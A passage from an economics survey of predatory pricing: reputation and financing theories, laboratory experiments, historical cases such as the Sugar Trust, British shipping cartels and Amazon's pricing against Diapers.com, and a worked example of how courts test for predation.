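In both 1982 models, every entrant sees how the incumbent treated earlier entrants. In Selten's game, if only one town remains after a fight, the fight can't be profitable unless the last merchant is at least two-thirds likely to hear about it. With ten towns remaining, the minimum falls to about 7 percent for each merchant. Merchants must also recognize the price cut as a fight rather than a result of low costs. Milgrom and Roberts add that entrants must regard the markets as similar, or they will learn little about one market from a fight in another.

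The incumbent must also be reasonably patient. With Selten's payoffs, Kreps and Wilson's formula implies that an ordinary chain gives in to its first entrant if it values money earned in the next town at less than 40 percent of the same amount earned now.

Selten's backward induction starts from the last town, but real firms seldom know of a last market. Milgrom and Roberts show that if there is always another potential entrant, deterrence can be an equilibrium even when everyone knows that the incumbent is ordinary. Suppose entrants stay out until the chain accommodates somebody and come in forever afterwards. A fight then earns the chain nothing now and 5 in every later town, while accommodation earns it 2 in every town. The chain does at least as well by fighting if its discount factor is 0.4 or more. But the theory predicts very little, because accommodating everyone is also an equilibrium,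 as are many other patterns, such as a patient chain sharing every tenth market and deterring entry into the rest.

Rey, Spiegel and Stahl (2025), in *A Dynamic Model of Predation*, narrow the possibilities by assuming that firms respond only to the current state of the market. In their model, an incumbent operates in one market indefinitely, and new rivals appear at random. The incumbent can react to an entrant only after one period. Three outcomes are possible: the incumbent accommodates the first entrant permanently, the incumbent drives out each entrant in turn, or nobody enters because everyone expects a fight.

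Their conditions can be applied to the price war in the previous section. If the rival closes at once, a price of 35 costs the incumbent 725, and each later period of monopoly earns it 500 more than sharing the market would. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an entry cost somewhat above 400, there is an equilibrium in which every entrant stays out, because one period of profit without a price war would not cover the cost of entry. If entry costs less than 400, new rivals keep entering to earn that one period's profit. The incumbent can then profit from driving each of them out if the chance of a new entrant in any period is below about 34 percent.

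In both cases, permanent accommodation is also an equilibrium. An entrant that expects accommodation next period will accept a loss of 100 now, so fighting for one period would not drive it out, and the incumbent has no reason to fight. Each firm knows the other's payoffs, but the same costs and profits can support either monopoly or competition, depending on what the firms expect of each other.

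### Reputation in the laboratory

Experimenters can control how likely a tough player is, but not what the volunteers suspect. *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) used a lending game with the same structure as the chain-store game. A lender decides whether to lend, and a borrower then repays or defaults. Volunteers played it eight times in a row, with a small known probability that the borrower's payoffs made repayment more profitable than default. In theory, even borrowers who would gain by defaulting should repay in early rounds to protect their reputation, and default more often toward the end.

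Play came fairly close to this prediction. Camerer and Weigelt could explain the differences by supposing that players arrived with a "homemade" belief that there was about a 17 percent chance a borrower would repay even when doing so was unprofitable. In a chain-store game with b at 0.5 and eight markets, a suspicion of that size would keep out the first six entrants even if the experimenter had created no tough incumbents.

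Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, obtained similar results with the same payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, however, behavior shifted systematically in a direction the theory did not predict, and homemade beliefs could not explain the shift. When players use mixed strategies, predictions about the effects of changing payoffs are often hard to believe. In Kreps and Wilson's model, for example, a larger profit from an empty market makes entrants less likely to stay out after a fight, because a smaller chance of an empty market is now enough to repay the incumbent for fighting. It does not make an ordinary incumbent fight more often near the end of the game.

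Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested the chain-store game. One monopolist met a different entrant in each of eight periods. "Weak" monopolists earned more in any single period by accommodating the entrant, while "strong" ones always did better by fighting. Weak monopolists often fought every entrant in the early periods, whether or not the session included strong monopolists.

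In the sessions without strong monopolists, which come closest to Selten's original game, the volunteers behaved much as he had expected. Homemade suspicions might explain the early fighting, but Jung and colleagues rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's specific predictions and found important departures from more general versions of the theory. The volunteers seem to have understood that an early fight could discourage later entrants, but not to have followed the equilibrium's precise probabilities. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) describe the design as very stylized and note that experimenters have found it surprisingly difficult to produce predatory pricing in the laboratory.

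## Predation through a rival's finances, beliefs and costs

A reputation for fighting is valuable only if more rivals may enter. In the Chicago argument, a single rival survives a price war because it can borrow, can tell that the low price is temporary, and has costs that do not depend on which firm makes today's sales. Later economists showed that predation can be profitable when any one of these assumptions is false.

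### The long purse

The oldest financial explanation is that the incumbent can afford to lose money for longer than its rival. Lecture slides from Universidad Carlos III de Madrid present a 1984 game by Jean-Pierre Benoit that formalizes this idea with fully informed firms. In the numerical market, suppose the rival can afford one period of price war but not two, and the incumbent will keep its monopoly permanently once the rival is gone. If the rival is still there in the second period, the incumbent fights, because another period of war costs it 625 and wins it a monopoly worth 4,500. The rival knows it could not survive this, so it would leave during the first war. It also foresees the first war, so it never enters and no price war takes place.

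The theory's weakest assumption is that the rival can't raise more money. Telser and Stigler's objection applies to this assumption, so the theory needs a reason why lenders would stop funding a viable rival.

### How careful lending invites predation

In *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, Bolton and Scharfstein (1990) show how the way lenders control borrowers can encourage predation. A lender often can't see how much a borrower earned, so it discourages the borrower from hiding money by threatening to withhold the next loan after a poor result. That threat gives the borrower's competitor a motive to cause a poor result.

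Suppose the rival needs a loan of 300 in each of two periods. It takes in 600 in a good period and 200 in a bad one, and 80 percent of periods are good. Its revenue averages 520 per period, so the business is worth financing. But the lender can't tell a good period from a bad one, so it can only be sure of collecting 200. In the second period the rival has no further loan to lose, so it will always claim the period was bad and repay 200. The lender therefore loses 100 on the second loan and must recover it on the first.

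The following contract achieves this. After the first period, the borrower either repays 425 and gets a second loan, or repays 200 and gets no further loan. A borrower that has had a good period and repays 425 keeps 175 and can expect another 320 from the second period, for a total of 495. If it pretends to have had a bad period, it keeps 400. It therefore repays the 425, and the lender breaks even.

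Suppose the incumbent can raise the rival's chance of a bad first period from 20 to 80 percent by cutting its price. It gains 500 if the rival loses its second loan, so the price cut is worth 300 on average. Predation is profitable if the cut costs less than that. An earlier version of the work, *Agency Problems, Financial Contracting, and Predation*, emphasizes that this strategy doesn't require deception and can work even when everyone knows that the rival's business is sound.

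The lender can make predation unprofitable by sometimes granting a second loan after a bad period. If the price cut costs the incumbent 240, a 20 percent chance of a second loan is enough. The repayment after a good period rises to 430, and the borrower still does better by being honest. But if the price cut costs only 150, the chance must be at least 50 percent. A borrower would then pretend to have had a bad period unless the repayment was 360 or less, while the lender needs 437.50 to break even. The lender could also reduce the incumbent's gain by refusing some second loans after good periods, but with these figures it would still lose money. A lender that foresees the price war will therefore not make even the first loan, and the incumbent keeps its monopoly without cutting its price.

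Leniency must also be binding and known to the incumbent. After a bad period the lender loses 100 by lending again, so it would want to break its promise. The contract can't simply excuse defaults caused by predation because, as Bolton and colleagues point out, proving the cause in court would be expensive and uncertain.

A price war can cut off credit in a second way, by using up the rival's own money. Suppose the rival has a project that costs 300 and pays 500 with a probability of 80 percent if its managers work hard. If they don't, the project fails, but they enjoy benefits worth 120. They will work hard only if success leaves them at least 150, so the lender can expect at most 80 percent of the other 350, or 280. The rival must put in the remaining 20. If a price war has used up that money, it can't borrow, even though the project would pay 400 on average.

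### Cable television in Sacramento

Bolton and colleagues apply the theory to a newcomer that challenged the cable television monopoly in Sacramento, California. The newcomer raised $6 million and built a network past 5,000 of the market's 400,000 homes. It planned to finance the rest largely with bank loans. The incumbent offered some customers in the newcomer's district basic service for $1 a month and gave free color televisions to some who had signed up with the newcomer. The newcomer needed to connect 25 to 30 percent of the district's homes to break even but connected only 170, and it stopped expanding after eight months.

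In one internal memorandum, the incumbent wrote of sending a message to the newcomer's bankers, which is unusually direct evidence that it was thinking about its rival's financing. The campaign cost about $1 million, and the incumbent estimated that it avoided losses of $16.5 million a year. It is less clear that the newcomer could not have borrowed. It had a line of credit it did not use, and its two main investors were wealthy but did not want to risk more of their own money. The case settled during the trial for $12 million, so no court decided why the newcomer withdrew.

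The financial theory applies when the rival is a small firm that depends on outside money and has to show early results, but not when it is a large company that finances its entry from profits elsewhere. The incumbent also needs better access to money than its rival, or its own lenders might cut it off first.

### Spoiling the entrant's experiment

A new firm often doesn't know whether its business is sound, and may enter on a small scale to find out. An incumbent can interfere with that test, a strategy that Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole named signal jamming in a 1986 paper.

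In an example from Bolton and colleagues, an entrant thinks there is a 30 percent chance that demand for its product is high. Entry costs $30,000 and brings in $50,000 if demand is high but only $10,000 if it is low. Expected revenue is $22,000, so the entrant would stay out if it had to decide immediately. A trial in one small market costs $5,000. If the trial reveals demand, the entrant will go ahead only when demand is high. Before the trial, it therefore has a 30 percent chance of gaining $20,000, which is worth $6,000 on average, more than the trial costs.

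If the incumbent slashes its price in the trial market, the entrant learns only how its product sells during a price war. It is back to an average of $22,000 and stays out, even if it doesn't believe the low price will last. In this example, the trial is worth only $1,000 more than it costs, so an entrant that sees more than a one-in-six chance of such interference won't run it.

Bolton and colleagues distinguish this from test-market predation, in which the incumbent gives secret discounts so that the entrant blames weak demand for its poor sales. Secrecy doesn't guarantee that this will work. Suppose the entrant would sell 100 units if demand were high and 60 if it were low, and a secret discount takes away 40. An entrant that suspects nothing will interpret sales of 60 as low demand. One that is sure of the discount will correctly interpret 60 as high demand and 20 as low. The incumbent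 may still keep discounting, because if it stopped, the entrant would sell 60 in a weak market, mistake this for high demand and be attracted to enter.

General Foods used open price cutting against Procter & Gamble in the coffee market of the eastern United States. It sold 43 percent of the coffee there, mainly under the Maxwell House brand, when Procter & Gamble began testing its Folger brand in a few cities in 1971. General Foods cut its price below average variable cost in those cities, in some for a year or longer, and in Syracuse it introduced a second brand with packaging that imitated Folger's. Procter & Gamble took eight years to complete its expansion in the East. According to its internal documents, General Foods' goal was to delay that expansion.

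The Federal Trade Commission dismissed the case in 1984. It treated the whole country as the market, and General Foods had only 24 percent of national sales. Even if the price cuts spoiled the tests, they only delayed Procter & Gamble, which could afford to wait and test again. A small firm with money for one trial would be much more vulnerable.

### Bluffing about costs

A low price can also mislead a rival about the incumbent's costs. Bagwell and Wolinsky show that the signalling model of limit pricing works in much the same way after entry, when the rival must decide whether to pay the fixed costs of staying. As before, a price that fully reveals the incumbent's costs does not drive out any rival that would have stayed with full information. But Roberts noted in 1985 that a firm expecting such price cuts may decide not to enter.

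An incumbent can bluff when its rival can't be sure whether the incumbent's costs have fallen. In an example from Bolton and colleagues, an incumbent that might have made a technical breakthrough cuts its price from $60 to $40, the price it would charge if the breakthrough were real. The rival may leave even if it thinks the incumbent is probably bluffing. Suppose the rival would earn 4,000 by staying if the incumbent's costs are unchanged, lose 1,000 by staying if they have fallen, and earn 2,500 by moving its capital elsewhere. It should leave unless it is at least 70 percent sure that the price cut is a bluff.

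Once the rival has left, the incumbent must raise its price to recoup its sacrifice, but the higher price shows that its costs were never low. The old rival or a new one can then enter. If the incumbent keeps the price at $40 to hide its true costs, it doesn't recoup. The bluff therefore works best where returning to the market is slow or expensive.

An incumbent can avoid this difficulty by using the bluff to buy the rival for less, because it then doesn't matter if the former owner later discovers the truth. Garth Saloner modeled this in 1987. In the numerical market, a rival that expects to earn 400 a period would demand 4,000 for its business. If it believed that the incumbent's unit cost had fallen from 40 to 20, it would expect only about 178 a period and would sell for about 1,780. The incumbent would save over 2,200, far more than the 625 that a one-period price war costs.

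### Learning by doing

In many industries, a firm's unit cost falls as it gains experience, so a sale today lowers the seller's future costs and denies its rival the same experience. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, modeled two such firms competing on price for one buyer after another. They found that the leader's advantage can keep growing. When it does, learning benefits society but makes the firms worse off, because they compete so hard for experience. If a firm can also avoid fixed costs by leaving the market, the model yields a theory of predation in which a price cut can push the rival out.

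The same price cut would make sense without any predatory purpose, because a monopolist might sell below its current cost to learn faster. In *The Economics of Predation*, Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2014) therefore split the incentive to cut the price into parts.

Suppose a firm's next unit costs 10 to make. The firm's future is worth 50 if nobody makes the next sale, 56 if the firm makes it and 46 if its rival does. Making the sale builds an advantage worth 6. It also prevents a loss of 4, but only if the rival would otherwise have made the sale. If the chance of that is 75 percent, denying the rival that experience is worth 3. The firm therefore prices as if the unit cost only 1 (10 − 6 − 3).

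Part of each gain depends on the rival's exit. Experience makes the firm a tougher competitor, which makes the rival more likely to leave. Suppose this accounts for 1 of the 6. A rival that misses a sale is also more likely to leave. Suppose this accounts for 1.5 of the 3. The gains that depend on the rival's exit then add up to 2.5.

Besanko and colleagues compare three definitions of predation without insisting on one. The example shows how each would change the cost on which the firm bases its price.

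| What the firm must ignore when setting its price | Incentive removed | Cost it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Gains from making the rival more likely to leave | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| All gains from denying the rival experience | 3 | 4 |
| All future gains | 9 | 10 |

The last rule is close to a ban on pricing below cost, and it also forbids a firm from investing in its own learning. Cabral and Riordan had already found in *The Learning Curve, Predation, Antitrust, and Welfare* (1997) that pricing below cost is neither necessary nor sufficient for predation. *Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model* (2016) uses the split to build tests for predation.

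### Price wars with and without the predatory motive

Besanko and colleagues then calculated how two firms would behave. In their main example, a firm's first unit costs 10, and its unit cost falls by a quarter each time its experience doubles, until the cost levels off at about 3.25. A firm that leaves the market recovers a little money. Neither firm can gain from building a reputation or has trouble borrowing, which makes predation harder to explain.

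The example has three equilibria. In the most aggressive, both firms offer to pay the first buyer about 35 to take their product. The winner then charges 0.08 for its next unit, which costs 7.5 to make. The loser has a 22 percent chance of leaving in each period until it makes a sale. Once it leaves, the winner raises its price to about 8.6, and no one else enters. In the most accommodating equilibrium, both firms start at a price of about 5, neither leaves, and both learn. The long-run price is 5.24.

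Costs and demand are identical in these two equilibria. If firms expect an early lead to bring a monopoly, they compete so hard for the lead that the expectation comes true. Besanko and colleagues found aggressive equilibria across a wide range of assumptions, especially where learning is fast, products are similar and leaving the market is easy. These equilibria sometimes occurred with almost no learning.

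Besanko and colleagues measured the effect of the predatory incentives by imagining an all-knowing regulator that can make firms ignore those incentives. In cases with several equilibria, making firms ignore only the gains from the rival's exit removed 49 to 69 percent of them, depending on which market features the researchers varied. The two broader rules removed at least 96 percent. Most of the equilibria removed were aggressive. The next table gives averages for markets that differ in speed of learning and product similarity.

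| What firms ignore | Long-run price | Buyers' long-run gain per period | Buyers' total gain, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.71 | 4.57 | 123.6 |
| Gains from the rival's exit | 6.43 | 4.88 | 122.1 |
| All gains from denying the rival experience | 5.89 | 5.46 | 121.3 |
| All future gains | 5.92 | 5.41 | 70.0 |

Every rule lowers the long-run price, but none benefits buyers overall, because buyers lose the very low prices that firms charge while competing for the lead. The overall loss is under 2 percent for the two narrower rules. It is 43 percent when firms must ignore all future gains, and the long-run price is then no lower than under one of the narrower rules.

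These averages cover hypothetical markets, so they don't predict what a rule would do in a real industry. Even in the model, ignoring the gains from exit tends to improve matters when costs fall by 25 percent with each doubling of experience, but to worsen them when costs fall by 30 percent. The model also has only two firms. With more, each would prefer that another firm pay to drive a rival out, since all the survivors would benefit.

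### What the rival expects next

Costs don't change with experience in the model of Rey and colleagues, but expectations matter just as much. Roy Shalem, Yossi Spiegel and Konrad Stahl explained why in a 2011 draft, an early version of that model. Suppose a small rival has an average cost of 4 and would sell at 6 if the incumbent accommodated it. If the rival expects the incumbent to fight in every period, a price of 4 is enough to make it leave. If it expects accommodation from the next period on, staying is worth 18 per unit in future profit at a discount factor of 0.9. It would rather stop selling for one period and lose 4 than leave, so even a price of zero would not drive it out.

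In the 2011 draft, predation can be an equilibrium only if the incumbent also deters all later entrants, because an incumbent that had to fight one rival after another would never recoup its losses. The published version also allows recurrent predation, in which the incumbent drives out each new rival in turn.

Recurrent predation isn't necessarily bad for buyers, and in a 2024 version by Rey and colleagues it can improve welfare. In the numerical market, predation is profitable for the incumbent if the chance of a new rival in any period is below about 34 percent. If that chance is also above about 12 percent, buyers do better than if the two firms shared the market permanently, because the price falls to 35 often enough to make up for the periods at 70. This gain has to be weighed against the cost of entry, which each new rival has to pay again.

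## What cases and experiments show about predatory pricing

Skeptics can accept that predatory pricing could be profitable in theory and still doubt that firms try it. Econlib's *Why Predatory Pricing Is Highly Unlikely* argues that there is little evidence that they do. It adds that the rarer predation is, the more often a successful prosecution will punish ordinary price cutting. To answer the skeptics, a case has to show that a firm gave up profit to weaken a rival and later earned it back. The best-documented cases date from before about 1930, when firms fought price wars more openly.

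### Standard Oil and American Tobacco

McGee searched Standard Oil's trial record and concluded that the company had grown mainly by buying its rivals. It charged less in towns where it faced competition, but he saw this as ordinary price discrimination, in which buyers with alternatives get a better price. Dalton and Esposito examined the same record and found considerable evidence of predatory pricing. Leslie's *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil* (2012) also challenges McGee's account. To tell whether a low local price was predation or price discrimination, one would also need to know what the oil cost to make and deliver.

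Standard Oil may also have been able to exclude rivals through secret railroad discounts. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* describes the South Improvement Company, formed in 1871 to negotiate them. Critics said the discounts put other refiners at a disadvantage. If so, Standard Oil could have excluded rivals without selling below cost, and McGee could be wrong to regard its rise as harmless even if he is right about its prices.

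The evidence on American Tobacco is more systematic because it concerns what the company paid for its rivals. Burns described how American Tobacco, which already dominated cigarettes, came to dominate chewing tobacco after a price war in the mid-1890s. In 1986 he found that predation lowered the price of the company's acquisitions between 1891 and 1906, both for firms it had attacked and for firms it had left alone. The firms it had left alone had not been drained of money by an attack, so their lower prices suggest that their owners had learned from what happened to others. But Burns did not compare these savings with the cost of the price wars, so his results do not show that predation was profitable.

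### The Sugar Trust

*Predation and its rate of return* (Genesove and Mullin, 2006) makes that comparison for American sugar refining. In December 1887, 18 firms with 80 percent of the industry's capacity combined to form the Sugar Trust. The price of refined sugar rose 16 percent, and Claus Spreckels, a Californian refiner, built a plant in Philadelphia. When it opened in December 1889, a price war began that lasted about two years. After the coffee roaster Arbuckle Brothers and a refiner named Doscher each opened a large plant, a second price war ran from 1898 to the spring of 1900.

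Sugar refining was simple enough for Genesove and Mullin to work out its cost. Making 100 pounds of refined sugar took about 107.5 pounds of raw sugar and, based on testimony and audits, about 26 cents in other running costs. In both price wars, the price of refined sugar fell below the sum of these costs for weeks at a time. During the second war, refiners lost an average of about 7 cents per 100 pounds, compared with a profit of 43 cents in the mid-1890s.

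Richard Zerbe argued in 1969 that the trust made no such losses and that entry had simply restored competition. He used yearly averages, which hide the months of selling below cost. Genesove and Mullin also estimated the price that would have resulted from ordinary competition between one large refiner and several small ones. The actual price during the second war was generally lower than this estimate, even when the estimate assumed that refining cost nothing beyond the raw sugar. The estimate is imprecise, however, and outside a summer pause the gap exceeded the statistical margin of error in only about one week in four.

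The summer pauses are evidence that the trust cut prices to hurt the entrants. Demand for sugar peaked in summer, when people canned fruit. The trust had spare capacity and its rivals did not, so it would have made most of the extra sales, and a price war in those months cost it more than usual. Genesove and Mullin calculate that the second war paused when each dollar of harm to the entrants began to cost the trust more than about $4, and resumed when the cost fell back to that level. McGee was right that the larger firm loses more, but the trust was willing to lose up to about four times as much as the entrants. It also tolerated several small entrants in the 1890s. Cutting the price on all its own sales would have been an expensive way to hurt them.

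A sugar refinery had almost no other use, so a price war could not remove the new plants from the industry. But the trust could get control of them cheaply. At the end of the second war, Doscher's refinery and two older independents merged into a company controlled by the trust's president. The three refineries' owners received $424,000 a year in guaranteed dividends. Without a price war, they could have expected the refineries to earn between $1.36 million and $4.5 million a year, depending on how hard the firms competed.

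Genesove and Mullin estimate that the trust sacrificed $21.1 million in this war. They calculate the yearly return on that sum from each possible benefit.

| Possible benefit of the 1898–1900 war | Yearly return |
|---|---|
| Cheaper purchases, if rivals had expected the profit margins of the mid-1890s | 19.3% |
| Cheaper purchases, if rivals had expected hard competition | 4.4% |
| Slower entry afterwards, with the purchased refineries under the trust's control | 10.0% |
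| A larger share of sales in a truce with the remaining rivals | At most 3.7% |
| Convincing rivals that the trust had lower costs | 2.3% |

The returns on cheaper purchases assume that the savings last forever. The trust gave up control of the purchased refineries around 1911, after the government sued to break it up. If the savings lasted only 11 years, the return in the first row would fall to about 15 percent, and the purchases in the second row would not have repaid the cost of the war. The war was therefore clearly profitable only if the trust's rivals had expected comfortable profits, or if it also discouraged later entrants.

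Genesove and Mullin think the price war worked mainly through reputation. The owners of the three refineries sold at a price that made sense only if they expected a profit of about 4 cents per 100 pounds, much less than they would have earned even under hard competition. They probably expected more price wars. Differences in refining costs were too small to explain the low sale price. Genesove and Mullin found no sign that creditors were pressing the owners, although a shortage of money could also explain the low price.

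The first war is more direct evidence that the trust manipulated what its rivals believed. By mid-1891, the trust's president had secretly bought 45 percent of Spreckels's Philadelphia plant, yet the price war resumed that autumn. Early in 1892, three other Philadelphia refiners sold out for stock worth $10.8 million. At the profit margins from before Spreckels arrived, they could have expected to earn about $4.5 million a year. Many of them learned of the secret purchase only from testimony in 1912. If the stake alone had been enough to prevent a price war with Spreckels, the trust had no reason to resume the war except to make the other three sell cheaply.

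Most entrants still did well. Spreckels earned about 18 percent a year on his Philadelphia plant, and Arbuckle Brothers, which refused to sell, earned about 12 percent. Doscher lost money because his business cost $4 million to set up and sold for $2.24 million. A rich or well-placed entrant could therefore profit from challenging the trust despite its reputation.

### British shipping cartels

Unlike a sugar refinery, a ship can move to another route. Scott Morton (1996), in *Entry and Predation*, studied three British cartels that ran scheduled services to South Africa, India and the Far East between 1879 and 1929. She found 47 cases in which an outside line entered a cartel's route, and the cartels responded with a price war in 14. A typical war lasted three months and cut freight rates by half. The entrant left after six of the wars, and the cartels accommodated the entrant in the other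 eight.

Scott Morton studied which entrants the cartels fought. Lines less than five years old were about 36 percentage points more likely to face a price war than older ones, and larger lines were less likely to face one. New lines usually had experienced managers but small cash reserves, so this pattern fits the long-purse theory. The time since a cartel's last war made no difference. A cartel trying to maintain a fading reputation would have fought more readily after a long peace, though one whose reputation was already secure would not have needed to.

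The sample is small, and Scott Morton did not have the cost data to show that the cartels priced below cost. Her evidence of intent is stronger. In one set of letters, cartel members discussed "punishing Strick", who owned a rival line, "by making him take unremunerative rates". Changes in supply and demand would not easily explain why rates returned to exactly their old level when a cartel admitted an entrant, even though no ships had left the route.

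Podolny and Scott Morton (1999), in *Social Status, Entry and Predation*, added information about the entrants' owners. The cartels were 40 percent less likely to prey on a high-status owner than on a low-status one. High social status may have indicated family money, which would fit the long-purse theory. It may also have made an owner seem a more trustworthy partner in price-fixing.

The shipping cartels attacked weak entrants, while American Tobacco preferred to attack its larger rivals. Scott Morton attributes part of the difference to what the firms owned. A cartel didn't need to buy a weak line's ships, because the line could take them elsewhere. American Tobacco wanted to buy its rivals, and a price war could save it the most money on the expensive ones.

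### American Airlines at Dallas

In the 1990s, small low-fare airlines began flying from Dallas–Fort Worth, American Airlines' main hub. American cut its fares and added flights on the routes they entered. After the small airlines left, American generally reduced its flights and raised fares to about their previous level. The Department of Justice sued over routes to Wichita, Kansas City, Colorado Springs and Long Beach. The government lost because the courts found that American's prices were above its costs.

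Edlin, Roux and colleagues (2019) argue in *Hunting Unicorns?* that American could win without selling below cost because its hub let it serve each route more cheaply than a newcomer could, even one known for low costs. On this account, the small airlines lost to a more efficient competitor. The extra flights are harder to explain, because a plane flying to Wichita can't earn money on another route, and falling fares are usually a reason to move it away. American may have found more passengers at the lower fares, or accepted a lower return on its planes to drive the rival out.

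Connan Snider developed a model of airline competition to examine whether American's expansion between Dallas and Wichita was predatory. Such models can compare the capacity an airline chose with the capacity it would have chosen if it had ignored the chance of driving out its rival. This is a better test than comparing fares with costs, but it depends on estimates of what the planes could have earned elsewhere. The government also claimed that American was protecting its reputation, and American did have many other routes from Dallas to defend.

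### Amazon and Diapers.com

Brad Stone's history of Amazon, *The Everything Store* (2013), describes how the company undercut and then bought Quidsi, the start-up that owned Diapers.com. After Quidsi turned down an approach from Amazon in 2009, Amazon cut its prices for diapers and other baby products by up to 30 percent. In 2010 it started a program that offered parents further discounts. Quidsi's executives calculated that Amazon was on course to lose $100 million on diapers in three months. Quidsi depended on outside investors, who became reluctant to provide more money as its growth slowed. In November 2010 Quidsi agreed to sell to Amazon for about $545 million, although Walmart had offered more. According to Stone, its owners feared that Amazon would cut prices further if they sold to Walmart.

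These events fit both the long-purse theory and Yamey's argument that a price war can be a bargaining tactic before a purchase. It is less clear that Amazon recouped its losses. It closed Diapers.com in 2017, saying it could not make the business profitable, and large retailers such as Walmart and Target still competed with Amazon for parents' spending. If the price war was profitable, it was probably because Amazon kept Quidsi from selling more kinds of goods or from joining Walmart, and neither benefit would be visible in the price of diapers.

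### Recouping by selling shares

Matthew Wansley and Samuel Weinstein argued in 2023 that the investors behind a start-up can profit from predation even if the company never recoups its losses, a strategy they called venture predation. The investors fund below-cost prices, the company drives out its rivals, and the investors then sell their shares to buyers who expect the company to earn monopoly profits.

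The three-period price war in the numerical market costs 1,694 and loses money if entrants return after five periods. Suppose the owners sell the company as soon as the rival leaves, to buyers who think the monopoly is equally likely to be permanent or to end at once. These buyers will pay 2,500 more than they would if the company still shared the market. That premium is worth about 1,823 at the start of the war, so the original owners gain 129 and the new owners bear the loss.

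Uber was one of Wansley and Weinstein's main examples. The ride-hailing company did not report a yearly operating profit until 2023, but some early investors had sold shares at a large gain years before. A more innocent explanation of the same facts is that low fares attract passengers, more passengers attract drivers, and more drivers shorten the wait for a ride. Spending on low fares could therefore have been worthwhile even if every rival survived, and Uber's main American rival, Lyft, did survive.

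A more general objection is that share buyers have good reason to ask whether a monopoly will last. If they judge this correctly on average, early investors can profit only when the company is likely to recoup its losses from customers, as in ordinary predation. If share buyers are too optimistic, they pay for the customers' low prices. Customers may still lose if a better company closes because it could not raise as much money. Venture predation is therefore plausible when share buyers are overconfident, but the fact that early investors got rich from a loss-making company is not enough to prove it.

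### Looking for predation in the laboratory

*In Search of Predatory Pricing* (2010) describes a laboratory experiment that Smith and Isaac first published in 1985. They created the conditions that economists considered most favorable to predation, defined what would count as a predatory price, and found no predation.

As Bruttel and Glöckner recount, Glenn Harrison observed predatory pricing in a 1988 experiment where firms could compete in several markets. But he ran only one session, and *Predatory Pricing: Rare Like a Unicorn?* (2008) reports that three replications did not reproduce the result. Results changed with a simpler design in which firms saw who had entered before they set their prices. An incumbent could then charge a monopoly price when it was alone and punish an entrant when one appeared. The earlier experiments may therefore have failed to produce predation more because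 they were complicated than because firms were reluctant to prey on rivals.

Heine and Sluijs (2026), in *Exclusionary Pricing by State-Owned Enterprises*, found that firms excluded rivals by pricing below cost in every version of their experiment. In one version, a private entrant that was more efficient than the state-owned incumbent survived the low prices and eventually displaced it. In another, the state-owned firm aimed to increase social welfare rather than profit, but it still priced so aggressively that the entrant left. After a rival had left, the remaining firm charged a monopoly price, which made buyers worse off.

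Edlin and colleagues studied incumbents that can exclude a rival without losing money. Their 228 participants, students at the University of Hamburg, played seven rounds of a four-period game in pairs. The incumbent's unit cost was 20 and the rival's was 30. Each firm paid 250 a period to operate and gave up 50 it could have earned elsewhere. The number of units buyers wanted was 80 minus the price, and they bought from the cheaper firm. The rival could not break even if the incumbent charged 37 or less.

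Both players knew all these figures. Once the rival had entered, the incumbent's most profitable response was to undercut it, so a price of 30 excluded the rival without sacrificing profit. By a strict definition, this is not predatory pricing. In theory, the rival should never enter, and the incumbent should charge the monopoly price of 50.

When the incumbent could charge any price, it charged exactly 50 in 83 percent of cases before entry. After entry its average price was 34.9, and 75 percent of its prices were low enough to exclude the rival. No incumbent charged less than its own unit cost. Entrants profited in only 13 percent of the periods in which they competed with an incumbent, and their average loss was 235. Of the 93 entrants that had time to leave before the game ended, 57 left.

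Other participants played the same game under one of three rules that limited the incumbent's prices. The first banned prices below the incumbent's unit cost, the second banned price increases after the rival left, and the third banned price cuts of more than 20 percent after the rival entered.

| Rule | Average price before entry | Share of incumbents' prices after entry that excluded the rival |
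|---|---|---|
| No rule | 49.6 | 75% |
| No price below cost | 49.1 | 69% |
| No price rise after the rival leaves | 50.0 | 66% |
| No cut of more than 20 percent | 46.2 | 50% |

The ban on prices below cost had little effect because the incumbents did not want to price that low. The ban on later price rises kept the average price at 39 after the rival left, instead of about 50. When the players were experienced, buyers gained 11 percent from this rule and 17 percent from the limit on price cuts, compared with no rule. But both rules weakened competition while both firms were in the market. The limit on price cuts also reduced total welfare, because it attracted rivals with higher costs, whose entry duplicated the fixed cost of operating.

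### Price wars that never happen

None of these studies can be used to estimate how common predation is. Scott Morton's count of 14 price wars in 47 entries is the closest to a frequency, but it covers only three cartels, at a time when such wars were legal. Most other cases are known because somebody complained, sued or held an inquiry. A victim that has sold out to the predator has little reason to sue, and one that failed early may not be able to afford it. Court records therefore include too few price wars that worked quickly, relative to those the victim survived. Historians introduce the opposite bias by studying notorious trusts, which were more likely than other firms to have preyed on rivals.

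Successful deterrence leaves even less evidence, because a rival that expects a price war may never enter. New rivals did not reduce the Sugar Trust's share of capacity below 80 percent until seven years after its first price war. The Trust's reputation may have kept investors away, or few people may have known how to run a refinery. Airlines' responses to Southwest are unusual because economists could date the threat of entry separately from entry itself.

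When Edlin and colleagues ran their experiment without a predatory pricing rule, 96 percent of potential rivals entered in the first round but only 42 percent in the last. An observer who saw only the last round would find that most incumbents faced no competitor, charged a monopoly price and had never cut it. Edlin and colleagues could tell that the fear of price cuts was keeping rivals out because more rivals entered when a rule limited those cuts.

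## How courts and economists tell predation from competition

A court cannot rerun a market to see what would have happened without a price cut, so it has to judge the cut from whatever accounts and documents the accused firm kept. Lawyers and economists have proposed several tests for this, and a hypothetical firm shows where the tests give different results.

The incumbent has fixed costs of 2,000 a year, and each unit costs another 20 to make. Alone in its market, it charges 80, sells 120 units a year and makes a profit of 5,200. A rival with higher costs then enters at a price of 60. While the rival stays, the incumbent's yearly sales are 200 minus twice its own price. The rival will leave if the incumbent charges less than 55.

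| Incumbent's price | Units sold | Average total cost | Yearly profit while the rival stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 45.0 | 1,200 |
| 50 | 100 | 40.0 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 140 | 34.3 | −600 |
| 15 | 170 | 31.8 | −2,850 |
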